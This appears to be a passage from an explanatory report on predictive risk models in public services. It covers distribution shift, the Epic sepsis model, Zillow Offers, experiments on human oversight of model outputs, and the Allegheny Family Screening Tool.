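Conformal prediction gives a list of plausible outcomes instead of a single answer. The list is designed to contain the true outcome in, say, at least 90% of cases. Suppose the city knows the outcomes of 99 past applicants whom the developer kept out of the training data.

1. For each of them, the developer calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what really happened. The more surprising the outcome, the higher this number.
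2. The developer sorts the 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.7.
3. For a new applicant, the system lists every outcome whose number would be 0.7 or less, which means every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 30%.

A household with a 10% risk of homelessness gets a list with only one outcome, keeping its home. For a household with a 45% risk, the list includes both outcomes, so the caseworker can see that the prediction is too uncertain to rule out either one.

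The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new case and the 99 old ones could have arrived in any order with equal probability. Then the new applicant's number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however bad the model is, which is both the method's appeal and its weakness. For example, a useless model might give every household a 9% risk. Of the 99 past applicants, 90 kept their homes and have the number 0.09, while 9 became homeless and have 0.91. The 90th smallest number is 0.09, so every new household's list contains only "keeps its home". The lists are right for 91% of households, but they are wrong for every household that becomes homeless.

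After the rise in households without a lease, about 10.6% of applicants become homeless. The same lists are now right only 89% of the time, less than promised. If only the mix of cases has changed, statisticians can correct for it by giving more weight to past applicants who resemble the new ones. They can also calibrate separately for each outcome so that frequent successes don't hide the failures, but this requires many more records of homelessness. Neither correction works if the link between features and outcome has changed, because past cases contain no information about that change.

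### How much accuracy models lose

Gardner and colleagues measured how shifts affect predictions from tabular data, the rows and columns that most agencies work with. They assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in which the test cases deliberately differed from the training cases, and tried 19 methods. The table shows results on some of these tasks for standard models that the researchers had tuned on familiar cases.

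| What the model predicts | What differed in the new cases | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil answers the next question correctly | School | −34.5 |
| Whether a low-income person has public health insurance | Disability status | −14.5 |
| Whether a college has a low completion rate | Type of institution | −11.2 |
| Whether a child has high blood lead levels | Poverty level | −5.1 |
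| Whether a household with a child received food stamps | Region | −2.4 |
| Whether an adult is unemployed | Education level | −1.3 |

The researchers included only tasks on which strong models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, so an agency can't use the results to estimate how often a shift does harm. Among these tasks, the harm varied widely. A food stamp model lost little accuracy when it was used in another region, while a model of pupils' answers became nearly useless at a new school.

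Models that did better on familiar cases generally did better on new ones too, with a correlation of 0.81. Accuracy fell most where the outcome rate had changed most. Accuracy on familiar cases and the change in the outcome rate together accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on new cases. An agency can't use that finding as an early warning, though, because it doesn't know the new outcome rate until the outcomes occur.

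Several of the 19 methods were meant to withstand shifts. Some train a model to do well on the worst plausible mix of cases, and others look for patterns that hold in every region or group in the training file. None eliminated the loss in performance on new cases or consistently did better than the standard models. When these methods narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new cases, it was because they did worse on the familiar ones. The methods designed for a change in the outcome rate often did worse on both familiar and new cases.

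A small gap between accuracy on familiar cases and accuracy on new ones is a poor reason to choose a model. If one model is right for 85% of familiar cases and 80% of new ones, and another for 78% and 77%, the second has the smaller gap but is less accurate on both. Officials should ask for the accuracy on new cases.

### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it.

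Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. As mentioned earlier, the model's AUC was 0.63, well below the company's 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The alerts identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, the group an alert could have helped most.

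On Karandeep Singh's account in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the main problem was target variable bias, which had been there from the start, rather than old training data or the move to a new hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh and the other Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores from after doctors had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

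A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital system shows how much the timing of the scores matters. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when researchers counted scores from the whole stay. This fell to 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, little better than chance, for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was partly detecting doctors' suspicions through the tests and treatments in the record.

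Epic disputed the 2021 findings. According to Healthcare Innovation, the company replied that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms, and that a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina had linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The objection about the threshold is fair for the number of alerts, but the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The South Carolina study addresses what hospitals ultimately want to know, whether fewer patients die, but the link doesn't establish that the alerts caused the reduction.

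There is also good evidence of real shifts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and the total number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but the study did not measure accuracy. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off without waiting for evidence on accuracy, because nurses complained that there were too many. It did so in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

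How well a model predicts can also vary between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

Epic released a second version in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that development began in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, so the study may have influenced the project but can't have prompted it. Epic adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. It also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it, according to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

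Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. The old version's range is the clearest sign that accuracy depends on where a model is used, because the researchers used one definition of sepsis throughout. The new version kept most of its accuracy when they counted only scores from before clinicians had shown any suspicion of sepsis. They can't say how much of the improvement came from local training, because all four systems had trained the new version locally and none ran a copy without local training for comparison.

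Even with local training, no single threshold suited every hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another 37. At those settings, 13% to 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. The results leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a routine blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the score so early. At Michigan, these excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

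The alerts could also have affected the test. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them. The alert would then make its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, which suggests that the effect was small. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version for live predictions, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

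### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, ran a programme called Zillow Offers that bought, renovated and resold homes. It had to forecast what each home would sell for months later, at a time when the pandemic had pushed prices up quickly. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). That November, Zillow announced it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

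Zillow Group (2021) reported that it had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It predicted a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter and said it lacked the capacity to renovate and resell homes as fast as planned. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which he said was far greater than the company had expected.

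The cause of the overpayment is less certain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) noted that the company had first blamed a labour shortage, and concluded that Zillow had misread the market. Investors who sued Zillow give a different account. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), a Western District of Washington court order that summarises their claims, describes a programme called "Project Ketchup", meant to speed up buying after Zillow fell behind its competitors. According to the complaint, purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%.

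These are allegations. The courts have so far decided only that the investors may sue as a group, and Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025) reports that this ruling survived an appeal in September 2025. The homes Zillow sold that quarter went for about $387,000 on average, and 7% of that is about $27,000. The write-down averages about $31,000 for each home it bought. If managers often added close to the maximum, their overrides could account for much of the loss, even if the forecasts were no worse than before.

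The homes Zillow bought may also have differed from the homes it made offers on. Suppose two houses look the same in the data, but one will resell for $380,000 and the other for $420,000. A forecast of $400,000 is right on average. If the company offers that price for both, the owner of the better house may know it is worth more and refuse, so the company buys only the worse one. Any estimate of how much this contributed at Zillow would be a guess.

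An organisation can separate a bad forecast from a bad override if it records the model's figure, the price it offered, and the result. If the model suggested $380,000, a manager offered $400,000 and the home sold for $370,000, then $10,000 of the loss came from the forecast and $20,000 from the override. A public agency that stores only the final decision can't tell whether the scores or the staff were at fault when a programme goes wrong.

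### What to ask for before use

Before approving a model, an official should ask for the dates of the training data and a list of what has changed since then, including laws, eligibility rules and the way staff record outcomes. The developer may not know about these changes, so the official should also ask caseworkers and, in the rent-aid example, the court. The official also needs to know where the data came from and how the populations of those places differ from the local one.

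Officials should ask separately which cases the vendor excluded, because it can leave out the hardest ones and report a good result for the rest. A hospital might be less pleased with an AUC of 0.82 if it knew that the figure left out almost a third of its sepsis cases. The rent-aid city should ask what happened to applicants with missing records, and whether the training data includes people who never signed a lease.

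The official should then ask for performance by period and by group, with the number of cases behind each figure. A five-year average can hide poor performance in the last year. The results should come from cases like those the model is actually used on, each taken at the point when staff would see the score and before they have acted on the problem.

The last item is a condition for withdrawing the model, which the agency should write down before it gets used to the scores. The condition can be an event or a measurement. In the rent-aid example, a moratorium on filings or a change in who may apply should suspend the ranking until someone reviews it, regardless of the stability index. Measurements could include a stability index above 0.25 for any feature on an agreed list, or a homelessness rate among low-score households above an agreed limit.

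The city has to work out whether it could detect a breach of such a limit. The change in leases would raise homelessness among low-score households from 5.8% to 8.4%. In a phone survey of 200 of these households, about 17 would be homeless instead of 12. That difference could easily be chance, so the city would need to reach several hundred. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues mention a simpler safeguard: requiring periodic re-approval, so that a model lapses unless somebody makes the case for keeping it. Later sections cover the legal duties to monitor and whether staff notice a shift without such checks.

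A condition is of little use unless a named person has the authority to act on it and the agency has another way to make decisions immediately. The rent-aid city could use a lottery or a ranking based on a few simple questions, if its staff still know how to run one.

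## Do people notice when a model is wrong?

An agency that runs none of these checks depends on the people who read the scores to notice that something is wrong. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with one kind of experiment. Participants judge cases whose outcomes the researchers already know, such as whether a past defendant was rearrested. Some participants see a model's output and others don't. The researchers compare how often each group, and the model by itself, is right.

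### When people and models do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with a model's help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or model, was better alone (g = −0.23).

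Results varied widely, depending partly on the type of task and partly on whether the person or the model was better alone. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as most officials who use a score do, pairs did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, pairs did better on average (0.19), though the margin of error included zero. Pairs outperformed both the person and the model when the person was better alone (0.46), but did worse than the model alone when the model was better (−0.54).

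One set of experiments shows both patterns with models that were right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model, which was worse than the model alone. When identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

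Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, propose tracing these gains and losses by sorting cases according to whether the person's first judgement, the model's output and the final decision were right. If the person always keeps an answer that matches the model's, only the disagreements matter. The pair then beats the model alone only if she overrides it rightly more often than wrongly.

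Suppose a caseworker and a model each judge the same 100 past applicants.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right | 60 | 10 |
| Caseworker wrong | 20 | 10 |

Alone, the caseworker is right 70 times and the model 80 times. They disagree about 30 applicants. If she can't tell who is right and keeps her own answer in half of those cases, the pair gets 75 right on average, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the model would. To beat the model, she has to get more than 20 of the 30 disagreements right, because she would get 20 right by always accepting the model's answer.

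Noticing a model's mistakes gets harder as models improve, because the person is right in fewer of their disagreements with the model. Campagner and colleagues draw on seven clinical case studies to describe a "dominance trap", in which a model's large advantage also weakens people's efforts to correct it. They also found that a person and a model together can do better than either alone, despite automation bias, provided that they tend to make different mistakes.

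### Learning from results

The experiments may have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and were never told the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included a condition with feedback on outcomes. The effect of combining person and model, compared with the better of the two alone, was g = 0.12 with feedback and g = −0.17 without it.

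The gap was wider when the model explained its output (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). But only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and the margin of error around 0.30 includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways.

Berger and colleagues conclude that the literature underestimates what people and models could do together. They may well be right, but officials, like the participants, often lack timely feedback on outcomes. The caseworker in the rent-aid example learns what happened to an applicant months later, if at all, and Berger and colleagues say that late or noisy feedback hinders learning.

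Immediate feedback can help people catch a model's errors. In an experiment with logic puzzles, described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, feedback and rewards raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, still less than half.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found in three randomised experiments that people without feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them. That is reasonable if their own judgement is sound. But if an official and the city's model both treat an eviction filing as the natural sign of housing trouble, she will trust the model more because it agrees with her.

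### Unfamiliar cases

Most of these experiments test people on a random sample from the same dataset as the model's training data, which favours the model. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, added cases of a kind missing from the training data. In two tasks that used defendants' records, they trained the models only on people in their mid-twenties or older and used younger defendants as the unfamiliar cases. In the third task, participants had to identify people's professions from online biographies, and the unfamiliar cases were very short biographies.

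For each task, the researchers recruited 1,296 crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online, and divided them into six groups. Each person judged 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the group that had no help and from the model on the same cases. Random guessing would score 50% on the first two tasks.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
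|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the defendant break the terms of pretrial release? | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Will the defendant reoffend within two years? (COMPAS data) | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| What is this person's profession? | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

On familiar cases, people did worse than the model whatever help they had. On young defendants, people with help did about as well as the model, mostly because the model did much worse than it had on familiar cases. On short biographies, the model still did better than people.

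In the two tasks about defendants, people agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when the defendant was young. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people may be better at spotting the model's mistakes in unfamiliar cases. But in the pretrial task, the same difference appeared among participants who never saw a prediction and so couldn't have noticed an error in it. Their own guesses matched the model's mistakes less often for young defendants, so the result is weak evidence about whether people detect errors.

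A second experiment from the same year found the opposite tendency. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, found that people relied on the model more for unfamiliar cases, where it did worse. Warning participants that the model might perform differently on different data reduced this over-reliance. Showing them charts of the data and the model's performance didn't seem to help.

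In the biography task, people agreed with the model slightly more often on unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues think the short texts left participants too unsure to trust themselves. An unfamiliar case can make people doubt the model, their own judgement, or both, which may explain the conflict. An agency therefore can't count on its staff to become more careful when unfamiliar cases arrive.

It could instead show them an out-of-distribution score. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) reports an experiment with a similar score for diagnostic models. The score helped participants decide when to trust the output (r = 0.393, a medium effect). It helped most with images and least with data on body movement, which are harder for people to interpret. A tenant's record with several thousand facts is probably more like the movement data.

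Staff could also decide in advance where to use the model. In Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, 240 crowdworkers wrote keyword rules to select which online comments a model could judge for toxicity. The model's flags were more accurate with these rules than without them. Combining the two also beat using the keyword rules alone when the model was trained on comments from the same community, but did worse when it was trained on comments from elsewhere.

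In the rent-aid example, if a rule allowed the score to be used only for households with a lease, all 50 low-score families who lose their homes would be sent to a caseworker. But whoever writes the rule would first have to know that leases matter.

### Explanations

Many systems explain a score by listing the features that raised or lowered it most. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average, but individual studies have found both positive and negative effects.

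In some studies, explanations led people to accept more of a model's wrong answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which people who saw explanations sometimes deferred blindly to the model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a disinformation study in which written explanations made non-experts more accurate overall but also led them to trust the model blindly when it was wrong. Explanations that contrast the arguments for different answers reduced this over-reliance, but people then rejected more good advice.

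To get people more involved, Liu and colleagues let some participants in the defendant tasks change a person's age or number of earlier arrests and watch how the prediction changed. Participants rated this help as more useful than a fixed display of the important features, but it didn't make them more accurate or less likely to accept wrong predictions. In the COMPAS task, people who used the interactive version were more likely to name race and sex among the features that most influenced their own decisions.

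A pilot study for the same experiment shows why explanations are hard to use. One participant saw that, according to the model, a violent charge made a defendant less likely to break the terms of release, and thought it should make this more likely. The researchers suggest the pattern may be real, because people facing a serious charge have more to lose. This participant had only the information on the screen, whereas the computer scientists in the pneumonia case could ask physicians about a pattern like that.

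*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) provides the best evidence in favour of explanations. In five studies, 731 participants tried to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers varied how hard the maze was and how easy the explanation was to check. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much quicker to check. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation that is as hard to follow as the task is to do won't change their behaviour.

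That explains many of the conflicting results, but it is discouraging for public decisions. A person can check a suggested route through a maze in seconds by tracing it. A caseworker can check that a tenant owes the rent listed beside the score, but not whether the tenant will lose her home because of the debt. The explanation also wouldn't reveal that the model was predicting the wrong outcome. If the model predicts eviction filings, its explanation will list factors such as unpaid rent and a landlord who often goes to court. These do predict filings, so the list will look sensible.

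### Deciding before seeing the score

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, a system can be designed to require that effort, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 participants, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. One group had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait for it, and a third saw it only on request. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who got the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

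However, participants gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy thinking hard also benefited more than others, so an office can't assume that all staff will improve equally. If writing down a first judgement takes four minutes, doing so for the rent-aid city's 1,000 applicants would take about 67 hours. And a caseworker who has committed to a wrong answer may stick to it when the model is right, a pattern that Campagner and colleagues list as self-anchoring.

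Recording the first judgement also lets an agency tell whether a caseworker agreed with the model from the start or gave in to it, which may be worth more to the agency than the gain in accuracy. An agency that stores only the score and the final decision will count both cases the same way, so it cannot fill in a table like the one for the 100 past applicants.

### Professionals and civil servants

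Most participants so far were crowdworkers, who have no training in the decision and nothing to lose if it is wrong. Studies of professionals find both too much and too little reliance on AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a study of medical imaging in which physicians changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's wrong ones. It also cites a review by Hemmer and colleagues that found people more often rely on AI too little than too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the scan.

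In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested public decisions for automation bias and selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 participants and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and the researchers varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

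In all three experiments, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third did not do this. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert. If so, they could become less alert as memories of the scandal fade.

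*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports a study of about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias in the final decisions, though the participants' own biases still affected their decisions.

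The researchers also interviewed some participants, who said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. Some overseers may therefore have seen a problem but not thought it was their job to correct it, and training in detecting errors would not help them much. Others, like the doctors in the health-spending study, may have missed the pattern because they looked at one case at a time.

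### When a score changes the goal

A score can also affect how much people care about what it measures. Green and Chen (2021) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. They asked 2,140 members of the public to decide whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Both decisions involve more than risk, since defendants have an interest in liberty and the loans exist to help people.

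The researchers separated how a risk score can change people's estimates of risk from how it can change what they do about a given level of risk. The scores made people's predictions more accurate, but they also changed how people acted on risk. In the pretrial task, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%.

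To illustrate such a shift, suppose an official used to refuse loans to applicants with more than a 30% risk of default, but now that she sees a score, she refuses them above 20%. By the earlier formula for working backwards from a threshold, she used to treat one default as being as bad as 2.3 refusals of people who would have repaid, and she now treats it as being as bad as 4. The government's loan policy has become stricter, although nobody decided that it should.

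A test of accuracy would not detect this effect, and might make the scores look like a success. Green and Chen's participants weren't officials and the loans weren't real, so the size of the effect could be different in a government office. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a person in the loop will supply the values a model leaves out, because the model may change how much weight the person gives them.

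### Catching a wrong target

Green and Chen's experiment is unusual. Nearly all the others test whether people can catch a wrong prediction rather than a wrong target, as Guerdan and colleagues found in the review described earlier. The usual scoring method makes it hard to test whether people can catch a wrong target. Suppose a caseworker overrides the model and gives grants to five low-score families without a lease, three of whom would otherwise have become homeless. If the researchers score her against eviction filings, she has made five mistakes. If they score her against homelessness, she has caught three cases that the model missed and given two needless grants.

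*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants practised screening reports of child maltreatment with the help of a model. They could read a written account of each case, which the model could not use. After practice, novices disagreed with the model in ways that resembled experienced workers' disagreements, and they often used the written accounts to explain why. This is encouraging evidence that people can learn what a score leaves out. But agreement with experienced workers is only a proxy for good decisions, and people can get better at overriding a score without asking whether the agency should predict something else.

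A direct test could use the rent-aid example. Researchers would give caseworkers the same application files, including notes such as "will move out if the landlord asks". One group would see scores from a model that predicts filings, and a second would see scores from a model that predicts homelessness about as accurately. A third group would get the homelessness model with a few data-entry errors, such as rent debts entered twice, to measure how well caseworkers catch ordinary mistakes. Within each group, half would see the exact name of the target beside the score and half would see only "housing risk".

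The researchers would measure whether caseworkers override the low scores of families who are about to leave without a filing, and whether anyone reports that the model predicts the wrong outcome. The form would need a box for reporting this. The researchers could then show everyone the full list of 100 proposed awards, sorted by whether the household has a lease, and ask again to see whether people are better at judging a pattern than a single case.

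Such an experiment is feasible. If 20% of caseworkers object to the target when the label is vague and 35% do when it is exact, about 140 caseworkers per label would usually be enough to detect the difference. The city could also easily act on such a result, since it could correct the label on the screen long before it could build a better model.

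## What happens when officials use these models at work?

Officials usually have more to draw on than participants in an experiment, including case records, colleagues, and experience with similar families or defendants. Most studies that follow officials using scores in child protection, schools and courts examine what they do when a score seems wrong for the case in front of them. There is much less evidence on whether anyone questions the model's goal, and the clearest example comes from a county that changed its own tool.

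### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline about possible neglect, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the case, meaning send an investigator. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the child-protection tool mentioned earlier, has given screeners a score based on the family's past contact with child protection, the courts, welfare offices and mental-health services. State law requires an investigation when a call alleges abuse or severe neglect, so the score plays no part in those decisions.

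*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool's first version, which contained two models. One predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care, and the other whether someone would report the child to the hotline again. The tool converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the case. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

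A second report is a doubtful sign of harm, since a hostile neighbour can call as often as a worried teacher. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) records that a second version, introduced in December 2018, changed the outcome the model predicts. The department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) similarly explains that high re-referral scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. Later versions predict only foster-care placement. The agency questioned what its model treated as a bad outcome and replaced that outcome a little over two years after launch, a change that no number of overrides could have made.

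An ethics review before the launch had not prevented the problem. According to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the two reviewers found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives at the time. Accuracy supports that conclusion only if the tool predicts the right outcome, and the version they approved included the target that the county later dropped.

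The remaining target, placement, still depends on the county's own decisions. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and an investigation can lead to a placement, which then counts as a correct prediction. The hospital records described earlier suggest that the scores track harm to children, but they can't show how many placements were necessary. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports a broader objection, from reviews of such tools and workshops with the people affected, that the tools predict what may go wrong in a family and leave out its strengths.

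### Policy choices inside the score

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained the county's training data for 2010 to 2014 and the weights of a later version of the model. Its paper, *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), argues that several choices the model's developers treated as technical were policy decisions.

One was to give each household the score of its highest-scoring child. The analysis gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the five-year-old, but the county's rules put the whole family in the high-risk group because of the teenager's score. In the data, this method would have labelled 33% of households with a Black member high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Differences in the number of children don't explain the gap. The household score has some justification, because the county already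 required staff to assess every child in a report, and a sibling may be the one in danger. But a screener who sees only the household's label can't tell which child's score produced it. The developers had also tested the model's accuracy mainly on individual children, although staff use it on households.

The scale is easy to misread. A score of 20 means the predicted chance of placement would have been in the top 5% of the test data, but fewer than half of the children with that score go into foster care.

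Another choice was to use as much information as possible, including whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. A parent can't remove such a record, however old it is. About 65% of reported households with a Black member had the jail marker, compared with 40% of the others. When the ACLU's researchers retrained the model without the juvenile probation data, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, while the share of families with a probation record who were labelled high risk fell by over 10%. Removing the mental-health data and all the "ever" markers as well still lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

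These figures show that accuracy gives the county little reason to prefer one version, so it has to choose on other grounds. They don't prove that the county should drop the data, because a tiny change in average accuracy can still mean missing some children in danger. Screeners don't get to make this choice, because the developers have settled it before screeners see a score.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

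Faulty database queries during the tool's first months allowed researchers to test whether screeners notice errors. The queries returned zeros for some facts about families, such as earlier contact with child protection, so the screen sometimes showed a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the screeners' decisions. They used 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate.

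The screeners took the tool into account. They sent investigators in about 45% of cases both before and after its launch, but they chose different cases. Among families whose correct placement score was 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners also did better than someone who just followed the displayed score would have. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When investigators visited these under-scored families, they opened a case for more than half, compared with 15% of the others. Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those that should not have had it. That difference is modest, although some of the mislabeled calls may have justified a visit whatever their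 score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons the screeners caught so many errors. The screeners could hear the allegation and look up the family's records, which still had the correct information that the tool was missing. They had also learned to judge these records before the tool existed, unlike screeners hired since. Finally, the tool didn't explain its scores. A list of the factors behind a score might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the file.

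The study is some of the best evidence that officials can catch a wrong output. But it measures errors against the score the same model would have given with correct inputs. A screener who closed a case because she thought re-referral was a poor reason to investigate would have counted as missing a high-risk family.

### "That's not what we decide"

In interviews, screeners did express doubts about the tool's goal. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed agency staff and watched them work. Screeners said the tool didn't match their job, because they had to judge whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted what the county might do over the next two years. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) adds that staff had received very little information about how the tool worked, found some of its behaviour odd,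 and made a game of figuring it out together.

The law supports the screeners' objection. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States. They note that the law allows child-protection agencies to act when someone has harmed a child or created a substantial risk of imminent harm. The tool doesn't use the facts in the current report, so its prediction can't fully match that standard. A family with a long history may get a high score even when the new call describes nothing illegal.

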